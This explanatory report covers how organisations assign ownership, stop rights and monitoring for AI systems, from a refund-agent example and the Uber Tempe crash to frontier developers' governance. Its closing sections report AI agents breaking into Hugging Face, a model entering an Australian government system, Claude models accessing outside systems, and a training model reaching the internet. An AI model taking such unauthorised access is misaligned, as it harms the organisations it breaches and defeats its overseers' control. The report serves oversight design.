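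In this example, the company's largest loss, about $96,000, occurs because no one is named beside "restart". The weak assignments for night monitoring and "stop" cost about $55,000 more. Naming someone for "restart" could have prevented the larger loss, but names alone would have done less to limit the loss on the first night, because the sound version also depends on an alarm that measures refunds and a supervisor who is free to respond to it. If she were also handling 40 angry telephone calls, the agent might have run until morning in that version too.

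### One owner or several

One reason to have a single owner is the problem of many hands. When three departments share responsibility for the refund agent, noticing that the night alarm measures the wrong thing isn't clearly any one department's job. Others can ask a single owner about the alarm before anything goes wrong, and she has a reason to check it herself because she can't expect a colleague to do it.

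Defenders of collective accountability reply that no one person understands the whole system. The engineer knows how the model changes, the lawyer knows what counts as a reportable leak, and the head of customer service knows neither. Naming her as the owner may also make the others less vigilant. An engineer who suspects that an alarm is badly designed may keep quiet because the agent is "her system". Adding a second reviewer can cause the same shirking. A single owner also gives the company a convenient person to dismiss after a failure that the budget committee made likely.

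These are good reasons to hold several people to account, but those people need not be jointly accountable for the same thing. The engineer can answer for the alarm working as designed, the night supervisor for responding to it, and the head of customer service for whether the design covers the agent's likely failures. If the budget committee refused her request for a night supervisor, the record should show the refusal and the committee should answer for it. Similarly, both pilots in an airline crew must speak up, but the captain remains in command.

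Co-ownership can work when two people run one business area together, for example in a job share. Each should then answer for all of it, as British regulators normally expect of senior managers who share a role. If each answers for half, they will eventually disagree about which of them is responsible for a fault. Co-owners from different departments are riskier because their bosses may give them conflicting instructions, so the company should decide beforehand whose view prevails.

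A single owner for the whole arrangement is therefore the better default, with other named people accountable for their own parts. The evidence is mostly indirect. Neither the British surveys nor the Asana findings compare how often AI systems fail in companies with one owner and in companies with several. Such a comparison would be difficult because the companies with the most complicated systems probably name the most people.

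### Deputies and reorganisations

An owner will sometimes be asleep, ill or on a plane, so the matrix needs a deputy for each role. The deputy should have her own login and know when she is in charge. A note saying that "the team will cover" the owner's holiday leaves no one person accountable while the owner is away. Everyone who works with the system should be able to find out who holds the authority at any time, as on an offshore platform.

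A deputy needs only enough authority to receive reports, call in staff and answer questions after a stop. Requests to widen the agent's permissions can usually wait until the owner returns. If the owner will be away for months, the company should appoint a new owner, because a temporary deputy has little reason to fix long-standing problems such as a faulty alarm.

Reorganisations are more dangerous than holidays because people may not notice the gap. Suppose the company merges customer service into sales, and the head of customer service leaves. The matrix still lists her title, and alarms still go to her old department's email address. The new head of sales may not know that she is now responsible for an AI agent. If she does know, she may have a conflict of interest, because generous refunds might help her meet her sales target.

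The company could adopt a rule that ownership passes to the departing owner's manager until somebody else accepts it in writing. If nobody accepts within, say, two weeks, the agent loses its permission to make payments. This gives senior people a reason to care about a form they would otherwise ignore. Removing permissions after a deadline would be a poor rule for a system that people depend on for their safety, such as the hospital's scan-reading tool. In that case, the manager should remain the owner until somebody else accepts.

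Along with access to the system, the outgoing owner should give her successor a record of unexplained alarms, approved exceptions and promises the supplier has not kept. The successor should be free to reassess the system, since she did not decide to launch it. After a month or so, it becomes harder for her to say that she only inherited its problems.

### When a supplier provides the system

The company in the example didn't build its AI model, and the fault began with the supplier's update. Third-party systems are common. They made up 39% of all AI systems in the 2026 survey, and 53% of those that firms rated as highly material, according to Lewis Silkin. Firms also knew less about them. For systems they had developed themselves, 77% relied on deep technical understanding, but only 24% did so for third-party ones. In the FCA survey, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts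 for highly material third-party systems. TSB's experience is a reason to worry about that reliance.

A contract can set out who pays for a failure, but the company using the system still needs its own accountable owner for oversight. The FCA already holds financial firms responsible for AI they buy, and the Competition and Markets Authority's guidance on consumer law, updated in October 2026, applies the same principle to AI agents that deal with customers. The procurement manager should not be the owner, even if they negotiated the contract, because they don't control how the company uses the agent.

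The contract should split the right to act, the right to stop and the duty to monitor between the two companies. For the refund agent, the supplier could update its model only after giving perhaps two weeks' notice, and the company could stay on the old version while it tested the new one. The update on Saturday night was in effect a launch that nobody at the company had approved. A supplier may reasonably insist on installing urgent security fixes at once, but it should then tell the night supervisor as well as the procurement department, so that she knows to watch the agent more closely.

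The company and its supplier should each be able to stop the agent without the other's consent. The supplier may learn of a dangerous fault from another customer, and the company may see bad refunds that the supplier cannot see. But the supplier should not be able to restart payments, because it doesn't know whether the company is ready and it may lose fees while the agent is off. Each should have to report faults promptly to named people at the other who are available at night.

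According to Lewis Silkin, firms are increasingly asking suppliers for audit rights, information about how models behave, and terms on incidents and model updates. The owner should read these terms before the company signs, because she will need them. If something goes wrong at midnight, she needs access to the agent's logs and to a person who can explain them, which a right to audit the supplier once a year doesn't give her.

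A small customer may have to accept the supplier's standard contract, but it can still keep the most important power by building its own way to stop the system. The refund agent pays customers from the company's account, so the company can block the agent's access to that account whatever the contract says. This leaves customers waiting, so the company also needs another way to handle refunds. The Paypers reports that British regulators expect financial firms to have fallback options and to understand their reliance on a single model. However, only a minority of firms in the 2026 survey had tested their plans for leaving a cloud supplier.

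The division of responsibilities between supplier and customer can also shift. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system it has bought, or substantially modifies it, can legally become the provider, with the provider's duties. An engineering team might retrain a hiring tool without realising that this has changed the company's legal position. The matrix should therefore treat retraining or rebranding a purchased system as a new launch, so that the owner must approve it and the lawyer can object.

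## Equipping the owner and testing the stop

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and the software, and to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains how both the software and the employee failed.

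The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, for example from a vehicle to a bicyclist. Each time, it disregarded her earlier positions, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to delay hard braking for a second at this point, in case of a false alarm, and relied on the operator to act. The operator had been looking down for about five seconds while her phone was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the impact, too late to avoid it.

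The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But the NTSB also found that Uber had removed several protections against an inattentive operator.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that simplified recording, and it gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The remaining operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no colleague sat beside her to notice if she looked at something else. Other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two operators, according to Fortune (2019).

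Uber also turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg moved. The factory braking system avoided her in 17 of them, though the simulation assumed that the system's sensors worked perfectly.

A camera in each car filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the video, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, in less than a year they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's video before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received a reward for her performance in late 2017. The reward was based on professionalism, collaboration and "initiative/ownership",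 so she could earn it without anyone checking that she watched the road.

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for a neighbouring county. Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part and, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted, gave no further explanation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

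The backup driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers disputed what she had been looking at, saying it was a work messaging program on another phone. They also said Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car alone. The prosecutor told the judge that she had "one job and one job only".

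### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when a system fails, the nearest human operator can end up taking the blame, even though she had limited control over it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A *moral crumple zone* protects the technology instead, because people conclude that the operator was at fault and the technology works.

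Elish's examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Under the certification rules she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control. If the pilot then fails to cope, the autopilot has not malfunctioned, so only the pilot is left to blame. But pilots who rely on automation lose some of the skill and awareness they need at that moment. An approval process for an AI system can have the same flaw. If the software only "proposes" refunds, every bad refund that goes out is by definition the reviewer's mistake.

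Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had not delivered the dose, and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish points out that the operators could detect the malfunction only when patients reported pain. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault. In Tempe, by contrast, the police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. An organisation can apply this by limiting its first report of an incident to what happened and addressing the cause only after someone has examined the whole system.

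Elish is writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. The Tempe operator is an imperfect example of Elish's idea, because she had enough control to prevent the crash and chose to stream a television show. But the NTSB calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of monitoring automation that rarely fails, and says people are very poor at this kind of monitoring. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe and had already caught some using phones, so it should have expected that one would eventually look away at the wrong moment.

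It is fair to hold the operator responsible for not watching the road, and also to hold someone at Uber responsible for removing her colleague and leaving the videos unwatched. Uber had made this second responsibility hard to carry out well, because its head of operations was also its safety manager and lacked experience in safety management. The same person was supposed to keep the cars running and to object when running them was unsafe.

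### What the owner needs

An accountable owner can also become a crumple zone if the company names her but doesn't give her the means to do the job. FedScoop's opinion article *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* warns that a reviewer may satisfy a formal requirement while lacking the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge the system. For the refund agent, the head of customer service needs all of these, along with a budget, a working stop, a deputy and a pay arrangement that does not penalize her for using the stop.

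The owner should receive information without having to ask for it. Uber had the video it needed but didn't look at it. Each week she should get the number of refunds paid and refused, the errors found in samples, and any alarms that nobody answered. She should also be able to open individual cases herself, because otherwise she would depend on summaries from the team whose work she is judging.

Reviewing this material takes time. If Uber's 40 cars in Tempe had each run for 12 hours a day, they would have recorded 480 hours of video a day. Checking 5% of it would have taken 24 hours, or an hour and a half for each of the 16 supervisors. That is manageable, but few people will do it on top of a full day's work, so the company should set aside hours for oversight in the owner's week and remove another duty. Software can reduce the time required. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sound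 a chime when the person driving looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor.

The skills the owner needs depend on the purpose of the oversight. Dinstein and Kim, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recommend subject knowledge if the aim is accuracy and legal knowledge if the aim is compliance. For a chatbot that decides refunds, they suggest experienced customer service staff with the authority to intervene.

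Someone who knows what a correct refund looks like may still not recognise a failing system. The lawyer Nanda Min Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that training should cover how an AI system fails as well as how it normally works. Htin's example is Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021 after its automatic engine control malfunctioned and the pilots did not check the engine instruments for several minutes. The company could give the owner and her night supervisors the agent's records from a mix of ordinary and faulty days and see whether they can tell which are which.

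The owner's budget should cover the people she says the system needs. Htin discusses a formula from American negligence law, under which a party is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. A company can use the same comparison to set the budget. In the Saturday night example, weak monitoring and an unclear right to stop cost about $55,000. A night supervisor on $70,000 a year would pay for herself if she prevented a loss of that size about every nine months. If the company still refuses to hire a supervisor, the owner should be free to switch the agent off at night.

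The owner has to be able to use the stop without anyone else's permission or help. After the crash, Uber let any employee report a concern and request a suspension of testing. This is useful but weaker than a right to stop, because the cars can keep driving until somebody agrees. The owner should be able to log in with her own account and halt the agent's payments at any hour, even if the agent's software has crashed. She and her deputy should both have practised this.

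Stopping the agent also costs money, which should not count against the owner's targets. If the agent is off for a day, staff spend 100 hours handling its requests by hand, which adds $3,000 to the customer service budget at $30 an hour. The company could charge this to a central account. Someone in finance should still review the total, because a department that never pays for stops has less reason to fix what causes them.

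An owner who cannot get what she needs should ask the company to narrow what the system does until she can oversee it with what she has. If the company refuses that too, she should decline the role in writing. Declining could hurt her career, but accepting would let the company claim that the system has an owner.

### How to run a stop drill

In a stop drill, staff have to notice a deliberately introduced fault and halt the system. The drill can reveal problems that the decision-rights matrix doesn't show, such as a supervisor's expired password.

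The company can run the drill on a copy of the refund agent, with invented customers and no real money. The copy should send its alarms to the staff who would normally receive them. Someone from outside the team should run the drill and be ready to end it if a real fault occurs. The company might announce the first drill but give only the month of later ones, because people who expect a fault will find it faster.

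1. Inject a fault. The person running the drill makes the copy grant every request under $200 and notes the time. The payments should stay below the automatic limits, which would otherwise halt the agent before anyone had to notice. The company can test those limits separately.
2. Time the detection. This ends when a person realises that something is wrong, which may be long after an alarm first sounds.
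3. Time the decision. An observer notes whom the supervisor calls before she acts. If she calls someone to ask for permission, she doesn't really have the right to stop, even if the answer is yes.
4. Time the halt. This runs from her command to the last refund the agent issues.
5. Check queued actions. The observer looks for refunds waiting at the bank, emails scheduled for later, failed payments that the software will retry, and other copies of the agent that are still running.
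6. Restart. The finance controller and the risk manager decide whether the evidence is good enough. After the restart, the observer checks that the agent has not paid anyone twice or lost any unfinished requests.

The company should then fix whatever went wrong and repeat that part of the drill. The restart needs as much attention as the stop. A two-hour halt during the day leaves about 500 requests waiting. The engineers should release this backlog gradually, because an agent that clears it in a few minutes could do two hours' worth of damage if the fault is still there.

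A drill on a copy cannot prove that the real stop works, so staff should also pause the real agent occasionally. If the agent receives one request a minute on a quiet night, a ten-minute pause would delay about ten customers.

### What each minute of delay costs

The refund agent handles about 4.2 requests a minute during the day. If a fault makes it pay every request, and staff take ten minutes to stop it, it will pay about 42 further refunds. The true number would be slightly lower, because refunds above $200 wait for approval. Suppose a drill shows that the ten minutes divide like this:

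| Stage | Time taken | Refunds paid meanwhile | Refunds avoided by halving the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 6 minutes | 25 | 13 |
| Decision | 3 minutes | 13 | 6 |
| Halt | 1 minute | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 10 minutes | 42 | 21 |

Halving the detection time would prevent 13 refunds, while even an instant halt would prevent only 4. The engineers may still want to start with the halt, since it is the part they control. Halving the decision time would prevent fewer refunds than halving the detection time, but it may be the easiest improvement, because the company might only have to tell the supervisor that she doesn't need to call anyone first.

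Detection is slower when the agent is less busy. If an alarm needs 20 refunds to detect an unusual pattern, it will sound after about five minutes during the day but after 20 minutes on a Saturday night, when one request arrives each minute. The engineers could set it to sound after ten refunds, but this would cause more false alarms.

Queued payments can matter more than any of these delays. Suppose the bank sends the agent's refunds in batches every 15 minutes. Up to 63 refunds could be waiting when the supervisor halts the agent. If her stop also holds the queue, the company may get back most of the 42 bad refunds. Otherwise, those refunds will go out after everyone thinks the problem is over.

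The same team might take 25 minutes in the next drill, so the company should run drills at different hours and plan for the slower results. Some systems act too fast for any team to stop. In Tempe, the operator had at most 5.6 seconds, which is too little time for an alarm and a telephone call. If a drill shows that people cannot stop a system in time, the company needs an automatic stop or a system that can do less harm.

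### Signs that ownership exists only on paper

Between drills, a company can check records it probably already keeps for signs that an owner holds the role in name only. Each sign may have an innocent explanation, so it is a reason to investigate rather than proof.

| Sign | How to measure it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve nearly everything | Compare refusals with the known error rate, and plant some bad requests | The system makes few mistakes |
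| Reviews take seconds | Find the share of reviews that took less time than reading the complaint would | Many cases are simple |
| Alerts have no assigned reader | Send a test alert of each type and count how many a named person answers on time | The alert is obsolete, and someone should delete it |
| The owner has left | Compare the list of owners with the payroll every month | A successor has taken over, but nobody has updated the list |
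| Nobody has used the stop | Count the past year's stops and drills, and compare them with faults that staff found later | There were no serious faults |
| Records show only the checks that found something | Ask how many checks staff did last month | Staff do the checks but don't record the clean ones |

A high approval rate is easier to interpret if the company knows roughly how often the system is wrong. If 1% of the agent's approval requests are bad, 400 requests should include about four bad ones, and the chance of none is less than 2%. A reviewer who approved all 400 has almost certainly missed something. Slow reviews are less informative, as the circuit-board experiment showed.

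The test alerts would reveal a problem like Knight Capital's unread emails. The last sign in the table comes from Uber, which kept records of its video checks only when they found a violation. It could not document how often it had checked, so nobody could tell whether it found only 18 violations because they were rare or because it seldom checked.

An auditor could ask the owner when the agent last stopped, who her deputy is tonight, and which of her requests the company has refused. If she has to get all the answers from an engineer, he may be the real owner. Payroll records would show only that she still works at the company.

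Someone who does not report to the owner should take these measurements and repeat them several months after launch, when many firms' monitoring is weaker. The company should not turn them into targets. A reviewer who is told that she approves too many refunds can refuse valid ones, and if she is told that she works too quickly, she can keep each case open longer without examining it more closely.

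### Can oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, objects to relying on human oversight. He surveyed 40 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that people cannot do the oversight that most of these policies call for. He argued that the policies therefore do harm, by creating a false sense of security and legitimising faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them. For example, an agency could buy a flawed tool for deciding who gets housing benefits, have a caseworker approve each decision, and tell critics that a human is in control.

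Htin points out that people will blame the caseworker for ignoring the data if she overrides the software and a tragedy follows, but they will also blame her if she follows the software and it discriminates.

Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would have to review and approve these justifications through a democratic process before an agency could adopt the algorithm.

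Prospect's *Human oversight is crucial for automated decision making* argues that Article 22 of data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions, should also prohibit decisions in which an official rubber-stamps a computer's score. The change would stop an agency from treating a signature as oversight, but it would not make the official any better at spotting errors. Htin warns that if a law requires people to do a task they cannot do reliably, it effectively requires them to break it.

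Htin would therefore place more of the duty on organisations. Those that use AI would have to design the overseer's role around what people can do. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume its developer negligent unless the developer showed it had followed a recognised process for managing risk. This would move liability towards people with more control over the system, but a developer could follow such a process carefully and still sell a bad product.

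Gaube and colleagues offer a better reply, because it works even if Green is right about the evidence. They accept that oversight is sometimes beyond human ability and can create an illusion of control. But their framework includes other layers of oversight besides checking outputs as they appear. In one, people look for patterns across many decisions and change the system. In another, compliance staff enforce legal and contractual duties. An analyst can see that a tool refuses disabled applicants twice as often as others with similar incomes, even though a caseworker may be unable to tell that one refusal was biased. However, the tool will have refused many people before the analyst has enough cases to see this.

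Green's criticism is convincing against any policy that requires a person to be present without checking what she can do, but much weaker against an organisation that measures its overseers' performance and is willing to act on the results. Planted errors and stop drills can provide some of the evidence he asks for, if the organisation collects it before deciding to launch.

Suppose a tool would make 100 bad decisions in every 10,000, and the case for launching it depends on reviewers catching 90 of them. If they catch only 30 in a test, the organisation should decide whether to launch the tool knowing that 70 would get through. If not, it should fix the tool, limit what the tool can do, or abandon it.

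Some systems would be wrong to use even if their overseers caught every error. A benefits agency might instruct its software to refuse valid claims in the hope that few people will appeal. Reviewers who checked the software's decisions against those instructions would find nothing to correct, so the owner also needs the freedom to argue that the agency should not use the software.

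## How frontier AI developers divide these powers

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its April 2025 policy on severe risks, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether to release a new AI model. OpenAI is a *frontier developer*, one of the few companies that train the most capable models. A bad release decision there can affect every company that builds on the model, even those that oversee their own AI systems well.

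### Who recommends, who decides and who can overrule

Before a release, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on what the model can do and another on the safeguards. It can recommend releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening the safeguards. The chief executive makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Under OpenAI's framework, he can also decide without the group, so it cannot block a decision by delaying it.

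It is clear who is accountable for a release at OpenAI, but the advisory group is not very independent, because the company's leadership appoints its chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. A member who objects often might reasonably worry about not being reappointed.

The stronger check is the board, which may reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, from September 2024, made the board's Safety and Security Committee independent of management. It also gave the committee and the full board authority to delay a release until the company addresses safety concerns. However, the committee relies on company leaders to brief it on major releases, so it could easily miss a problem that they missed or played down.

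The Safety Advisory Group still exists, but its role may have become less strictly defined. The 2025 framework has the group review every release that the policy covers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, requires a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use and then to public release, but states only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. The wording may be careless, or some decisions may no longer reach the group.

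OpenAI's Head of Preparedness role is in more doubt. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists the role among those that can propose changes to the framework. *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), a Russian article citing the Financial Times, reports that in late July OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team, which had assessed the most serious risks, and spread its work across other teams. This may put experts closer to the engineers who need them, but it also recreates the problem of many hands unless somebody is still accountable for the work as a whole.

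The Frontier Governance Framework names two companies as responsible, OpenAI OpCo LLC for California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI. The Irish company's board oversees the most serious risks for EU purposes. A regulator would know which company to contact, but not which person has to make sure that somebody is monitoring the models.

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether the safeguards were adequate. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, before going ahead. The officer also oversaw how the company carried out the policy and reported breaches to the board. The joint decision is closer to four-eyes control than OpenAI's arrangement is, because the second person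 approves the decision instead of advising on it.

The officer's independence was still limited. Jared Kaplan, who took the role in 2024, is a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, so he helped build the models he had to approve. Uber had a similar overlap when its head of operations was also its safety manager. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, so the officer's current powers may differ from those described here.

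Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework relied on committees. Staff prepared a *safety case*, a structured argument that a model's risks are acceptable. An "appropriate" governance body had to find it adequate before the model's general release. The framework listed several councils as examples but did not specify which one would review a particular model.

### Two people for access to the weights

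A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. The harm could be large, fast and irreversible, so copying weights is a good candidate for requiring two approvals beforehand.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its 2025 review *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that 11 developers' policies covered the security of weights. OpenAI lists "multi-party approval" among its controls on access to unreleased weights, along with encryption, continuous monitoring and detailed logs. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced two-party authorisation for access to weights, as part of stricter protections for its Claude Opus 4 model.

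In a typical arrangement of this kind, an engineer requests access to particular weights for a stated purpose. A second authorised employee approves the request, and the software grants access for a limited time and records what the engineer does. This is mainly meant to stop a dishonest employee, or an outsider who has stolen one employee's login. OpenAI's framework does not specify who should approve requests or what they should check. A teammate who approves requests would have the same weakness as one who reviews code.

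The two-person rule has to cover software as well as people. A developer's servers load the weights constantly to answer users, and nobody can approve each load. An engineer who could rewrite the server software without a second person's approval could therefore bypass the rule. The Preparedness Framework partly addresses this by recommending that more than one person approve any change to critical infrastructure.

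Developers can also slow down the theft of model weights. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. If the weights take up one terabyte and the limit is 10 megabytes a second, copying them out would take about 28 hours, which gives someone a chance to notice. As with the timer on a lone Minuteman launch vote, the delay helps only if someone is responsible for watching.

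None of this restrains a model that is already running. Even if a developer guards its weights perfectly, one of its agents could still break into another company's systems, as one developer's agent did in July 2026.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls. They resemble the three lines model with a board committee on top, except that the auditor comes from outside the company.

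| Layer | What it should do | What the reported text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent unintended access to other systems | Which result should halt a release |
| Internal checking team | Check that the controls and monitoring work, and that someone fixes any problems | Whether the team can delay a release |
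| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | What the auditor may see, and whether the public learns the result |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that someone fixes the problems | What happens if management disagrees |

"Alignment" here means whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the signatories committed their companies to these measures whether or not governments later require them.

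The accord assigns a good deal of monitoring. Its main omission is the power to halt a release, which the reported text gives to nobody. A determined committee would probably argue that its duty to ensure problems get fixed includes the power to delay a launch until they are. But a chief executive could reply that the company will fix the problems after the launch, and the text wouldn't settle the dispute.

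The accord is also voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard points out that it creates no common auditor and no standard way to test a model, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. In Bovens's terms, the board committee is a forum that can ask questions, but the consequences for a company that ignores its auditor are unclear.

Bill Wright of the data storage company Everpure told MeriTalk that auditors need records of what data trained a model, how the model changed and what it did after deployment. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio wanted more attention to what happens when a deployed system fails. Both companies sell products in this area, but Wright's point is hard to dispute, since the auditor of a refund agent could do little without the refund records.

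The companies' meetings also carry a legal risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. This may make developers more willing to agree on how to audit models than on when to stop training them.

### What three states require

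California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out. The law does not require one named owner, so OpenAI could name a company, rather than a person, as responsible.

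California also protects employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous channel for doing so. Developers must regularly update their directors and officers on these reports. These updates could matter more than the governance chapter of a framework, because they give the board information that has not passed through the manager responsible for the launch.

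New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and it gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred. California normally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois goes further by requiring safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring. California has since passed laws to create a process for validating AI auditors, which could help a board choose an auditor who is competent rather than merely agreeable.

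These laws strengthen the duties to monitor and report much more than the right to stop. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to fully shut down their models, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes provisions on internal risk management and third-party evaluation.

### What the 2026 incidents show about monitoring

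OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident dates the attack to 11–13 July 2026. A large group of OpenAI's agents, which the company was testing for cybersecurity skills, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

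The reported delays are worse in the Australian Medicare case. An OpenAI model gained access to an Australian government system in June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September. Detection therefore took one to three months, and OpenAI took another 10 to 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out.

These two delays are separate failures and probably have different remedies. Better alarms would have shortened the first. The second began when people at OpenAI already knew, so it depended on whether anyone had a duty to tell the Australians by a deadline. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI gathers information from its investigation and repairs, then reports legally reportable incidents within the required time. That is reasonable for a regulator, but the owner of a breached system needs to know straight away, because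 it may have to change passwords or check for stolen records. A short first message could give just the time and the system affected.

The state deadlines might not have helped. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A quiet intrusion into a foreign government's website could easily fall outside the definition. A developer should therefore set its own rule requiring someone to tell the victim of any unauthorised access, whether or not a law requires it.

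Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. It announced its first cases after OpenAI's disclosure, although the earliest dated back to April and the evidence had apparently been in its records for months. Somebody needs to review such records routinely, not only after a competitor reports an incident.

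An organisation that gives one employee the duty to monitor a thousand AI agents has not really assigned the duty, because she cannot perform it. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent a total of six days at OpenAI. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

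OpenAI says it now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. If that applied to a $100 million training run, it would add roughly $20 million. Whoever owns the monitoring needs enough authority to defend that expense when another team wants the computing capacity.

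California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general alleged the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The allegation has not been tested in court. But if the number is roughly right, the board committee should have had the list of incidents long before the attorney general did.

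### The stops that developers used

OpenAI paused some of its work several times in 2026. In early August, it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that the company paused some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for good results) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold.

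Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that the August pause would last "as long as it takes to get there", meaning until training runs met the new requirements (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). This is a better rule than a fixed period, which could end before the problem is solved.

OpenAI's written policy lagged behind its model development. In 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before it had any Critical model, but it was still rewriting the document in mid-August 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model. Staff may well have applied stricter rules than the old text required, but an auditor would have struggled to identify them.

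On 20 September, a model in training gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI made an emergency halt to the training and evaluation of its most capable models. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the halt lasted 11 days. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can cut off further output from its research models within 35 seconds of a stop command. This stop mechanism is part of the shared computing infrastructure, so each research team doesn't have to build its own.

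A thirty-five-second halt is impressive, but halting was never the slowest stage. In the Medicare case, detection took at least a month. The Control Room will be most useful if the people who watch the alarms can order a halt themselves, even at night, without a vice president's approval.

During the September halt, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make these documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The documents also need a reviewer who is free to reject them.

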